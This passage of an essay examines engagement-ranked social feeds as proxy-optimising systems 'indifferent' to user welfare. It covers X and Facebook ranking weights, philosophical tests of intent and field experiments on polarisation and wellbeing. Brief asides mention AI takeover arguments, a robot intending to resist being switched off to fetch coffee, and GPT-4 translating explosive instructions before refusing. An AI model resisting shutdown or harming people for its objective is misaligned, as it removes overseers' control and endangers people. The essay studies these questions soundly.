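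Concern can also be too weak to change the outcome. In the worked example, the system still picks D if λ is positive but below 0.04. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), similarly argues that slightly human-like preferences in an advanced AI would mostly not get humanity even a slightly nice future. It also denies that alignment, the match between an AI's aims and human ones, is a single scale. An AI that acts nicely 95 percent of the time may do so for many reasons, some of which would not last.

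This is also a fair objection to λ. A real system might give weight to users' safety but not their time, or to advertisers' welfare but not users'. To add λW to an objective, designers also need to measure W, and whatever they measure will be another proxy.

### Harm as a side effect and harm as a means

A feed that keeps someone scrolling until two in the morning makes them lose sleep, but their tiredness the next day is a side effect that does not raise the feed's engagement figures. When a post makes a user angry enough to reply, however, the harm is how the system raises its proxy. This looks like hostility from the outside, because the system learns what infuriates each user and supplies more of it. But λ can still be 0, since the anger does not raise the proxy unless the user replies.

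Moral philosophers make a similar distinction for people. Under the *doctrine of double effect*, which they usually trace to Thomas Aquinas, a person pursuing a good end may sometimes cause harm as a foreseen side effect if the good is important enough, but it is wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that end. In a standard example, one pilot bombs an arms factory knowing that some civilians nearby will die, and another bombs civilians to break the enemy's morale. The doctrine can permit the first raid but not the second, even if both kill the same number of people.

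Applying the distinction between indifference and hostility to software requires a way to tell what software intends, and philosophers have no agreed theory of that. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test. An agent intended to cause an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, provided that action were also guaranteed to cause the outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If Bob were going to get the money anyway, he would not want the fire, so he intended to get the money. If Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still want the fire, so he did not intend to destroy the car, although he knew the fire would destroy it.

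The test counts means as intended, along with final aims. If a robot must get beans and resist being switched off in order to fetch coffee, it intends both steps, since it could skip either one if the result were guaranteed.

Ward and colleagues then refine the test for agents with several reasons. Someone may give to charity to help people, to impress friends and to save tax, but would rather keep the money if giving brought only one of these benefits. Suppose the agent follows a policy π, and let Y be a set of outcomes and U the agent's utility, meaning whatever it maximises. The agent intends Y if there is an alternative policy π′ such that

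E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with Y fixed as it would be under π],

and no smaller set of outcomes would do. The last condition keeps out by-products, such as the charity newsletter that donors also receive. The full definition also limits Y to the circumstances in which the agent's choice makes a difference.

They apply the definition to a recommender system that earns 1 if a user watches and 0 otherwise. The user wants either comedy or drama, and the system knows which. The user will watch anything that matches this preference and anything addictive. Showing what the user wants and showing addictive content both earn a perfect score, so an indifferent system has no reason to prefer the helpful policy. If it shows addictive content, it intends the user to watch, because if the user were certain to watch anyway, any other content would earn the same reward. If the user has fallen asleep with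 the app running, the system still earns its point, but it does not intend that outcome, because none of its actions could have changed it.

The same test would count a user's anger as intended when a feed relies on anger to produce replies, because a calm post would serve the feed equally well if it were guaranteed to cause the same anger and so the same reply. But the test would also count anger as intended in a system that valued anger for its own sake. Distinguishing the two systems requires a second test that breaks the link between the harm (anger) and the proxy (replies).

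| Role of the harm | If the harm will happen whatever the system chooses | If the harm stops raising the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Side effect | The system chooses as before | Nothing changes, since the harm never raised the proxy |
| Means to the proxy | The system loses its reason to choose the harmful option | The system stops favouring the harmful option |
| End in itself (hostility) | The harm is no longer a reason to choose that option | The system still has a reason to choose it |

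X's change to its reply weighting in July 2026 came close to the second test. It made angry replies to strangers relatively less rewarding, and Bier reported a drop in ragebait. That drop would be expected if anger had been only a means to something else, because a system that valued anger itself would have had a reason to keep supplying it.

Harm that serves as a means is harder to remove than harm that is a side effect. If a platform reduces a side effect without lowering the proxy, optimisation creates no pressure to undo the improvement. But if the proxy is replies and angry users reply more, anything that calms them lowers the proxy. Further optimisation will then tend to find new ways to anger users and to single out those who are easiest to provoke. An indifferent system can therefore target particular people, but only while harming them raises the proxy.

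The definition by Ward and colleagues covers only *direct intent*, where the agent wants the outcome for its own sake or as a means to something else. The broader notion of *indirect intent* also includes side effects that are almost certain. Someone who blows up a plane to collect the insurance on it indirectly intends to kill the passengers. A company that knows that its feed harms people may be in a similar position, though legal fault depends on more than this.

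### Testing intention by behaviour

Because a system's beliefs are difficult to examine, Ward and colleagues also define intention by behaviour. A system intended an outcome if it acts differently when that outcome is guaranteed in advance. They discuss agents trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player must reach a coin. One agent had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When researchers put a coin directly in front of it, the agent still ran to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not, on its own, what it intended. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, did change course.

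They also tried the method on GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023. A user who suspected a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin, and GPT-4's answer was to call for emergency help. When the prompt added that an ambulance was already on its way, the answer changed to taking the aspirin. Under the behavioural definition, this change means the first answer was intended to get the user to seek help.

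A third case shows how the method can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. But GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive. Or the new wording may have changed how GPT-4 weighed being helpful against avoiding harm, in which case the first translation may have been intentional.

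Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural test agrees with their original definition for agents that respond optimally to every change in their environment and change their behaviour only when they gain by it. Real systems fall short of this to an unknown degree, and Neth notes that modelling AI systems as utility maximisers is controversial. A feed's ranking model may not adapt until someone retrains it on new reactions, so a fair test would have to cover both the ranking and the retraining.

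### Can software be indifferent?

Some critics think that even "indifferent" is the wrong word for software, because it implies an ability to care. Nobody would accuse a falling rock of indifference to the people it hits. *The Technology of Outrage* (2024) makes a similar argument about bias, suggesting that biased AI outrages people because they treat the systems as "ersatz moral agents". The paper argues that blameworthy bias requires certain connections between reasoning, deciding and acting, which none of the accused systems has. For instance, a system would have to reason about which of its options fit its own values. Blameworthy indifference presumably requires such connections too.

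The computer scientist Jaron Lanier objects that such talk conceals the role of people. In *The Myth Of AI* (Lanier, 2014), the essay Russell was replying to in his 2014 remark, he points out that automatic translation depends on fresh examples from millions of human translators. Companies present the service as a freestanding intelligence and do not pay the translators for their examples. He compares this to telling people that they are building pyramids for a god when the work benefits an elite. He is also sceptical of recommender systems, because people's choices already reflect earlier recommendations and nobody can tell how far the systems measure tastes and how far they manipulate them. On this view, any indifference to an angry user is the company's.

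The opposing view is that λ = 0 describes how a system selects its actions and requires no inner life. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that harm can be explained without mentioning hatred, emotion or conscious intention, and that psychological language can obscure the mechanism. It recommends asking how a system selects its behaviour, which actions it can take and what follows from them. It limits the argument to systems usefully described as pursuing an objective, since misuse, unreliable execution and organisational failure can cause harm in other ways.

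It is useful to describe the software separately from the institution because the software can do things that nobody in the institution chose. For example, engineers may put a weight on replies without deciding to make anyone angry. Holding the company responsible is reasonable, but it does not help an engineer predict what the system will do when a harmless option becomes available, whereas knowing the value of λ does.

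Much of the disagreement comes from using "indifference" in two senses. In Strawson's sense, it is a fault in someone who could have shown regard for others. He distinguished excuses for an act, such as "He didn't mean to", from reasons not to hold the agent responsible in the ordinary way, such as "He's only a child". When such a reason applies, people tend to take what he called the *objective attitude* and see the agent as something "to be managed or handled or cured or trained", which leaves room for fear or pity but not resentment.

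He was writing about human beings, but the objective attitude suits present software well. The people who build, buy and run the software can show disregard in the full sense, for example by leaving a weight in place after they learn what it does, so the objective attitude does not suit them. The two kinds of indifference also do not always occur together. Conscientious engineers can build a system with λ = 0 by oversight, and a malicious official can use an indifferent system to harm people by choosing a proxy that rises when they suffer, such as the number of people removed from a benefit.

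### Is indifference less bad than malice?

A hostile system is more dangerous than an indifferent one with the same abilities. It takes opportunities to do harm even when they do nothing for the proxy, and offering it a substitute or putting a price on the harm does less to stop it. Althaus, in *David Althaus's Shortform*, worries about sadists and fanatics gaining access to future technology. Sadists enjoy inflicting suffering, and fanatics may believe it is morally good to inflict extreme suffering on "wrongdoers", who may include most of humanity. He cites concentration camps and the Gulag as examples of what such motives can lead to. An AI like the one Yudkowsky imagined might kill everyone for their atoms, but it would have no reason to keep people alive to torment them unless their torment raised its proxy.

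The difference between indifference and hostility may matter much less to the victim. Option D reduces a person's welfare by 20 units whether λ is 0 or −0.5. In Strawson's example, people have reason to resent contemptuous disregard as well as malevolence. A person can also feel humiliated by a decision that nobody meant as an insult.

Indifference is also likely to be much more common than hostility. An objective that leaves out welfare has λ = 0 by default, while a value below 0 requires a deliberate choice or an odd accident of training. Few companies want to hurt their users, but many maximise figures that leave out part of their users' welfare. Indifferent systems may therefore do more harm in total, even if a single hostile system would do more harm than a single indifferent one.

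The doctrine of double effect complicates the comparison between indifference and hostility, because under it, using harm as a means is wrong even when nobody values the harm for itself. A feed that depends on anger is then worse than one that makes people lose sleep only as a side effect, although neither system's objective gives any weight to harm itself (λ = 0). But the doctrine applies to agents who can weigh reasons, so any blame falls on the people who know that anger brings replies and keep rewarding replies.

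## How feeds ranked by engagement choose what to show

The weight on replies is one number in a longer calculation that determines which posts a user sees. In 2023 Twitter, as X was then called, put the number of daily posts at roughly 500 million. A user reads only a few hundred of them, according to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*, so the calculation mostly serves to exclude posts.

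The company published parts of its ranking code in March 2023 and released a new system in January 2026. As PPC Land's *X exposes algorithm secrets* (2026) reports, the new system replaced hand-written rules with a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots. An update followed in August 2026, which also lets users check whether X has restricted their posts, according to Hutchinson (2026), in *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning*. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's walk through the August code with the help of AI, describes what happens when someone opens the feed:

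1. The system gathers a few thousand candidate posts. Some come from accounts the user follows, and a search model finds others that look promising given the user's history and latest reactions.
2. A ranking model makes about sixty predictions for each candidate, such as how likely this user is to like it, reply to it, copy its link, mute its author or report it, and how many seconds they will look at it.
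3. The system multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results.
4. It adjusts the totals and re-ranks the posts.
5. The best 50 go through a last check for posts that X does not want to show, and 35 reach the feed.

The adjustments in the fourth step keep the feed varied. An author's second post keeps 62.5% of its score, the third keeps about 44%, and later posts keep less, down to a floor of 25%. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow keep 75%. A further step penalises posts that are too similar to each other, and one post by a little-known author can get a boost so that it has some chance of being seen. None of these adjustments is based on whether the user would be glad to have read the post.

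### A worked example

The third step is a weighted sum. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the predicted chances of each reaction and w₁, w₂ and so on are the weights, then

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

Twitter was the first major platform to publish its formula for ranking posts by engagement, as the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan noted in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* Twitter published the weights separately from the main code because it changes them often. A like had a weight of 0.5, a reply 13.5, and a reply that the post's author then engaged with 75, according to ernests in *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*. The weights changed even in the first days. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from New York University's research centre CSMaP, quotes an early reading in which a reply was worth 27 reposts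 or 54 likes, and Narayanan mentions that Twitter had already updated the file of weights once.

In a simplified example that counts only likes and replies, the model predicts a 10% chance that a user will like a calm post and a 1% chance that they will reply to it. For a provocative post, it predicts a 2% chance of a like and a 5% chance of a reply. With the 2023 weights of 0.5 for a like and 13.5 for a reply, the calm post scores 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 13.5 = 0.185, and the provocative one scores 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 13.5 = 0.685. The provocative post scores nearly four times as much, even though the user is less likely to react to it (7% against 11%, if nobody does both).

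By August 2026, a like still had a weight of 0.5, but the weight of a reply had dropped to 5. X adds 15 to the reply weight for original posts by someone who follows the user and whom the user follows back. Bier called this a "15x boost", but by JOPR's reading of the code, it quadruples the weight, from 5 to 20.

| Weights used | Calm post | Provocative post |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.185 | 0.685 |
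| August 2026, account the user doesn't follow | 0.075 | 0.195 |
| August 2026, original post by a mutual follow | 0.25 | 1.01 |

A friend's calm post now scores higher than a stranger's provocative one, which fits Bier's statement that ragebait fell. But the highest score in the table goes to a friend's post that starts an argument. Replies still raise a post's score, though the increase now depends more on who is involved. These weights may be replaced too. On 20 October 2026, Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reported two further changes meant to make the feed depend less on likes, reposts and replies.

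Some weights are negative. In 2023 the formula subtracted 74 times the predicted chance of negative feedback, such as a request to see less of something, and 369 times the predicted chance of a report, according to Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*. A 1% chance of negative feedback would therefore have pushed the provocative post's score below zero. Social Media Today lists the 2026 weights as −234 for a report, −59 for a mute, −43 for "not interested" and −31 for a block.

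In these figures from X, the weight for reports multiplies the predicted chance that a particular viewer will report the post, not the number of reports it has received. JOPR explains that this is why one report does not cancel 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5), as some claimed after X published the figures. Reports are so rare that without a large weight the prediction would have little effect on the post's score. The same is partly true of replies, which are much rarer than likes, so a reply weight ten times that of a like doesn't by itself show that X considers replies ten times as valuable.

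Negative weights could in principle keep posts that infuriate people out of the feed, but they depend on people pressing the button, and someone angry enough to reply may never do so. Narayanan thought the 2023 formula at least avoided a worse signal, the time a user pauses over a post while scrolling, which would reward "trashy content that people can't help rubbernecking". The 2026 code does count viewing time, at 0.004 per second, so two minutes of viewing adds about as much to a post's score as a like predicted with certainty.

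### Why behaviour is a poor guide to what people want

Ranking by engagement assumes that people's reactions reveal what they want. Economists call wishes inferred this way *revealed preferences*, and have reasons to trust them over *stated preferences*, which are what people say they want. Survey answers may not predict what people do, and respondents may say what they think the researcher wants to hear.

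In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) built a model in which engagement is an unreliable guide to what users want, even for a well-meaning platform. Users in the model choose both impulsively, continuing to the next item if the last one was tempting enough, and deliberately, weighing the feed's value against the other things they could be doing. The platform wants to serve their deliberate preferences, but it can observe only how much they consume, which combines both kinds of choice.

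A simplified example with invented numbers shows how more tempting posts can leave users worse off. Someone opens an app to see one post, which is worth 10 points to them on reflection. Each post they read, including that one, takes time worth 1 point to them. After each post, they impulsively read another with probability p and otherwise stop, so they read 1/(1 − p) posts on average. At p = 0.5, they read two posts and gain 8 points overall. If the platform finds more tempting posts and p rises to 0.8, they read five and gain 5 points. At 0.9, they read ten and gain nothing, and at any higher p they would be better off deleting the app.

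Kleinberg and colleagues derive two patterns from their full model: long sessions that bring users little benefit, and users who quit cold turkey after the platform's engagement figures for them have risen steadily. Engagement can also rise because the posts have become better, since people have good reason to spend longer on a feed they value. A platform can't tell from consumption alone whether its posts have improved or its users are following one of these harmful patterns.

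Engagement can be a poor guide to what people want to see even when it isn't impulsive. A person may think carefully before correcting a false claim and still not want to see ten more tomorrow. In interviews for *Algorithmic recommendation and adolescent mental health*, young people described how the feed treated their curiosity, concern, disagreement or attempts to support someone as interest, and showed them more of the same material. A better model of self-control wouldn't fix this, because these users meant to respond as they did, and the error was in treating a response to one post as a request for others like it.

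A feed may also fill with angry posts because the user follows angry people or likes such posts. Researchers found that many viewers of extreme YouTube channels arrived through subscriptions and outside links, although earlier research had suspected YouTube's recommendations of leading them there. To blame the ranking, researchers have to separate its effect from that of users' own choices.

### What Twitter's ranking added

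*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit of Twitter's ranking algorithm, with hypotheses and analysis registered in advance. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users through an online work platform. A browser extension collected the first ten posts that the algorithm would have shown each person, while an overlay hid them for the time being. The researchers also fetched the ten latest posts from the accounts the person followed. This chronological feed reflects the person's choice of whom to follow, without any ranking.

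Participants then rated all the posts in random order. For each post, they judged which emotions the author expressed and how the post made them feel. For political posts, they also judged how partisan the post was, whether it attacked the other side, and whether it made them think better or worse of each side. Finally, they said whether they wanted to see posts like this one on Twitter.

The table gives the main differences between the ranked and chronological feeds in standard deviations (SD). The SD measures how much ratings normally vary, and here it is calculated from ratings of the chronological feed.

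| Outcome | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all posts | +0.47 SD |
| Anger expressed, political posts | +0.75 SD |
| Anger felt by the reader, all posts | +0.27 SD |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 SD |
| Partisanship | +0.24 SD |
| Reader's view of their own out-group | −0.17 SD |
| Reader wants posts like this, all posts | +0.06 SD |
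| Reader wants posts like this, political posts | −0.18 SD |

In the ranked feed, 62% of political posts expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed, and 46% expressed hostility to an out-group, compared with 38%. Anger was already common in the chronological feed. Much of it came from people users had chosen to follow, and the ranking increased it.

In the last two rows of the table, which are the most relevant to the proxy, users said they wanted the ranked posts only slightly more than the chronological ones, and they wanted the ranked political posts less. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the platform. Milli and colleagues had predicted that readers of the ranked feed would feel happier and less angry, sad or anxious, reasoning that a company that wants people to return would favour pleasant feelings. Readers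 instead reported more of all four emotions.

The audit is good evidence about what the ranking selected, since each user served as their own comparison. GPT-4 also rated the posts, with similar results.

However, the study covers only one point in time, and the chronological feed was not a pure baseline, because people choose whom to follow partly based on what the ranking has shown them. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. Whether such a feed has a lasting effect on attitudes is a separate question.

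### Ranking by what users say they want

If reactions mislead, a platform could instead rank posts by what users say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this with the data they had. Unlike their main audit, this analysis was exploratory. Each user had rated about twenty posts. The researchers scored each post 1 if the user wanted more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user did not want more, then kept the top ten.

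The resulting feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than the one Twitter would have shown, and readers felt happier. But nearly all the improvement in partisanship and hostility came from removing posts by the other side and posts that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common as before. When asked about individual posts, people seem to object to hostility mainly when they are its target.

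This is a real drawback, though the simulation may exaggerate it. The simulation had only twenty posts to choose from, half of them picked for engagement, so there may have been few civil posts by political opponents for users to approve of. Milli and colleagues also tried breaking ties in favour of posts without out-group hostility, which greatly reduced the hostility without showing users more posts from their own side.

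Asking about one post at a time may be part of the problem. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) distinguished clearly between posts that draw engagement and posts that an ideal feed should favour, and thought about the feed as a whole, including its balance of perspectives. Someone can answer "no" to each post by an opponent and still want a feed with some opponents in it. Adding up scores for single posts cannot capture that preference, whichever question produced the scores.

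Platforms use some surveys and "show less" buttons, but they still rank posts mainly by engagement because clicks are far more plentiful than survey answers or button presses. A company funded by advertising also has little reason to adopt a ranking that makes people leave sooner, although some platforms have found that ranking with survey answers improves retention.

### Posts at odds with users' values

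Epstein and colleagues asked about values instead of posts, using a questionnaire that covered 19 basic values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which researchers have tested in many cultures. A language model trained on human judgements then rated each post for the values it expressed. For each value, the researchers worked out whether expressing it made a post from a followed account more or less likely to appear in the "For You" feed.

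The ranking most favoured posts that expressed conformity to rules, the security of society or tradition, and it disadvantaged posts about caring, dependability and the protection of nature. The mismatch with users' own values was much larger for Democrats (an average correlation of −0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). In a preregistered replication, the correlation was again negative for Democrats (−0.20) but slightly positive for Republicans (0.04). The gap between the parties therefore seems reliable, but it is less clear that the feed conflicts with Republicans' values at all. Participants of both parties thought the feed fitted their values better than it did.

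The researchers suspect that the loop between angry replies and infuriating posts affects Democrats more, but they have little data on this. Only 149 participants contributed usable reactions, 961 in total, and if 6.8% of those were replies, that is about 65 replies. Epstein and colleagues also found that the most popular posts on X as a whole fit Republican values better, which is another possible explanation. Both could be true. Bier's admission about angry replies is evidence for the loop, but it doesn't explain the difference between the parties.

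A post that doesn't match a user's values may still be one they want to see. A person who values caring most may have good reason to read about crime, and Milli and colleagues found that users mildly preferred the ranked feed overall. Epstein's team has built a browser extension that re-ranks the feed by the user's stated values, but Epstein told 404 Media that this approach risks creating "value echo chambers".

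### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook gave heavy weight to conversation between friends before X did. In January 2018 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the news feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", and said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. The stated goal was users' well-being, but staff had also been worrying about a decline in comments and original posts.

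Hagey and Horwitz (2021) described the point system behind Facebook's change in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead*, a Wall Street Journal article based on leaked internal documents. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text 5, and a significant comment 30, with multipliers based on how the people involved were connected. Before multipliers, ten long comments from people quarrelling under a post counted three times as much as a hundred likes.

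Facebook's own researchers warned that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts, which the new system favoured. In *Five Points for Anger, One for a 'Like'*, a Washington Post article based on the same leak, Merrill and Oremus (2021) reported that company data scientists confirmed in 2019 that posts which drew the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news. Since 2017 the ranking had counted each angry emoji as five likes, the same as a heart.

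Publishers and political parties have also reported that Facebook's ranking favoured divisive or negative posts. Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that a divisive post about things white people say had done extremely well, while BuzzFeed's articles on self-care and animals struggled. In Poland, one party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from an even split of positive and negative to 80% negative, and attributed the change to the algorithm. Other European parties told Facebook that they had changed their policy positions to do better on the platform, and some worried about the effect on democracy. These are the parties' own accounts, and parties have an interest in blaming an algorithm for their tone. But the accounts describe people adapting to a measure, much as the rat-catchers of Hanoi did. This adaptation changes which posts are available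 to rank, so even a chronological feed would contain the nastier ones.

Facebook replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that partisan divisions had been growing since long before the platform existed. One of its vice-presidents said that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that the company had a team to deal with this. Both statements can be true, but neither answers the researchers' complaint that the formula rewarded harmful posts. The company did act on part of their advice by reducing the weight it gave to predicted chains of reshares for health and political posts, though the documents indicate that Zuckerberg resisted a broader change if it would substantially reduce engagement.

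Facebook cut the angry emoji's weight in its feed ranking in stages, reaching zero in September 2020. According to Merrill and Oremus, company data scientists then found that users saw less misinformation and disturbing content, and that their activity did not fall.

That change comes close to the test for distinguishing indifference from hostility, because it removed anger's contribution to the score and left the rest of the system in place. Harmful posts then became rarer, as one would expect if λ was 0.

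## What experiments show about the effects of ranked feeds on people

Harmful posts became rarer on Facebook after its ranking stopped counting the angry emoji, but this does not prove that users were better off. In an audit of Twitter, Milli and colleagues established that the ranking selected angrier posts and that people felt angrier when they read them. The audit did not establish whether using such a feed for months makes people angrier than using a different one would. The anger might pass in minutes, or the same people might pick up just as much of it from television.

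Field experiments test the effects of ranked feeds by randomly assigning people to different feeds on a platform they already use. Random assignment is needed because people who are already angry may prefer ranked feeds, which would skew a simple comparison between users of those feeds and everyone else. If the groups are large enough, they are alike on average in everything but the feed, so any later difference too big to be chance comes from the feed. Some participants drift back to their old settings, so researchers usually compare people by the feed they were assigned, whether or not they kept to it. This tends to understate the effect on those who did.

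Three claims that are often combined in public debate need separate evidence: that ranking by engagement changes what people see, that what they see changes their attitudes or mood, and that the harm comes from the proxy rather than from using social media at all.

### What ranking does to the posts people see

During the 2020 US election, a team of academics worked with Meta to test several changes to the Facebook and Instagram feeds. One experiment, described in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), moved randomly chosen users to a chronological feed for three months. It had around 40,000 volunteers, according to the news report *Social media use falls if algorithm-based feeds removed, study finds* (2023). Users with the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms. According to *A Primer on the Meta 2020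 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023), their exposure to uncivil content on Facebook fell by almost half, but the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds.

The second half of that result may not hold for Facebook's ordinary ranking. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that during the experiment Meta made 63 emergency changes to the ranked feed around the election, partly to hold back untrustworthy news. They estimate that the untrustworthy share of news views fell by about 24%. Guess and colleagues found 41% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. If the 24% drop had applied throughout the experiment, the gap without it would have been about 22%. The size of the correction is uncertain because the changes came partway through and the two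 teams defined "untrustworthy" differently.

Researchers can avoid this problem by building the feeds themselves, which the social network Bluesky allows. A team led by William Brady at Northwestern University randomly assigned 2,000 American Bluesky users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election, and analysed about 20 million posts. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, one was chronological, and one reduced the influence of extreme users who post often. Northwestern's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* reports that, compared with the chronological feed, the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it.

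Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) reports that the engagement feed showed 57.3% more political posts than the chronological feed after the election. Nearly a quarter of all Bluesky posts contained political language. If the chronological feed had the same share, nearly two-fifths of the posts in the engagement feed would have been political.

The third feed contained less toxic and outraged content than the engagement feed. Kellogg Insight attributes this to reducing the prominence of the loudest accounts, regardless of content. But the university's announcement says the feed also made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely, so some of the improvement may have been by design.

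### From exposure to attitudes

The 2020 experiments greatly changed what people saw but barely changed their politics. Besides the chronological feed, the researchers tested a feed without reshared posts and, on more than 23,000 Facebook users, a feed with a third fewer posts from like-minded sources. None of these changes had a detectable effect on *affective polarisation*, meaning hostility towards the other party compared with feelings for one's own. But Savchuk (2023) reports in *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook’s Role in Driving Polarization* that removing reshares left people knowing less about the news. Neil Malhotra, who helped lead two of the studies, told her that attitudes are "very sticky" and noted that people who find their feed dull may turn to cable television or other forums.

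Michael Wagner, the professor who evaluated the collaboration, considered the studies rigorous but thought Meta had influenced the agenda enough to affect the researchers' independence. Researchers ran the later experiments on X without the platform's help.

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), a preprint of a paper that *Science* published in 2025, describes an experiment that changed the content of feeds more directly. A language model identified political posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, such as partisan animosity or support for undemocratic practices. These posts made up about 11% of participants' feeds. For a week in the summer of 2024, a browser extension moved them far down the feed for some participants, cutting exposure by 91%, and inserted extra ones for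 others, raising exposure by 23%. About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience, so few could have been giving answers they thought the researchers wanted.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer trial, which began that September and tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X at once. One ranking moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion or curiosity and moved down insults and outrage. Another added news from 95 credible and politically varied sources.

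Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, paid people to stay on one of the two feeds X offered in 2023, ranked or chronological. Because 24% of participants had already been using the chronological feed, the researchers could test the effects of switching ranking on as well as off.

| Experiment | Participants and length | Feelings towards the parties | Other results |
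|---|---|---|---|
| Piccardi and colleagues: fewer hostile posts | 727, one week | 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party | Less anger and sadness while scrolling, no lasting change |
| Piccardi and colleagues: more hostile posts | 529, one week | 2.5 degrees colder towards the other party | More anger and sadness while scrolling, no lasting change |
| Stray and colleagues: five new rankings, pooled | 9,386, six months | Gap between own and other party 1.5 degrees smaller | No effect on wellbeing; slightly worse experiences on the platforms |
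| Gauthier and colleagues: ranking switched on | About 1,200, seven weeks | No detectable change | Views on policy and current events 0.12 SD more conservative; no effect on wellbeing |
| Gauthier and colleagues: ranking switched off | About 3,760, seven weeks | No detectable change | No detectable change in political views or wellbeing |

The degrees are points on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), so these changes are small. The 95% confidence interval for the first change, 0.15 to 4.06, only just excludes zero. Piccardi and colleagues equate that change with three years of rising hostility between American parties, but hostility has risen by well under one degree a year. In the six-month trial, the gap narrowed partly because people cooled towards their own party, which not everyone would call an improvement.

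Changing the ranking across a whole platform might have a larger effect than these experiments found. The browser extensions did not work on phones, where most scrolling happens, and they left everyone else's feed unchanged. Stray and colleagues expect that creators would also become more constructive if a new ranking rewarded it. This is plausible, given that the Polish party turned negative to suit Facebook's formula, but an experiment that changes a few thousand feeds cannot test it.

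Gauthier and colleagues found that, among people who had been using the chronological feed, 25% of those who switched to the ranked one came to see the criminal investigations into Donald Trump as unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed. The ranked feed had led people to follow more conservative activists. If they had gone back to the chronological feed, it would have contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of those who never switched. Turning the ranking off doesn't unfollow those accounts, which may help explain why the 2020 experiments found so little. People who had deliberately chosen a chronological feed may also respond differently from those who kept the default.

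On Bluesky, users of the engagement feed thought their network was more hostile to the other party than users of the chronological feed did, and they judged less accurately what others would tolerate. The university's two accounts differ on whether they overestimated or underestimated others' tolerance. Kellogg Insight reports that they underestimated how tolerant others were of toxic posts, perhaps because they saw so many people objecting. This fits better with the team's remark that the direction of the error surprised them. Users' own posting, liking and sharing did not change significantly.

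### Young people's mental health

Adolescents who use social media more tend to report lower life satisfaction, as Lin (2025) mentions in a review for family doctors, *Smartphones, Social Media, and Adolescent Health Outcomes*. But that could be because unhappy teenagers turn to their phones more, or because trouble at home causes both the unhappiness and the scrolling. Trials that ask people to use social media less can rule out these explanations.

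*Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (May, Malouff and Meynadier, 2025) combined ten randomised trials with 1,491 participants in total. After correction for publication bias, reducing or stopping social media use lowered depressive symptoms by 0.25 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.10 to 0.41). An effect of that size would move someone with average symptoms to a position better than about 60% of people. Results varied considerably between trials.

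Much larger experiments found much smaller effects. Allcott, Stroud and Tucker (2025) compared people who deactivated Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the 2020 election with people who did so for only the first week. Deactivating Facebook for the full period improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 SD, and deactivating Instagram improved it by 0.041 SD. The Facebook effect would move a person from the median to about the 52nd percentile. The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) objected that the Instagram effect is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. An exploratory analysis suggested that women under 25 drove the Instagram effect, but this needs further study before it can be relied on.

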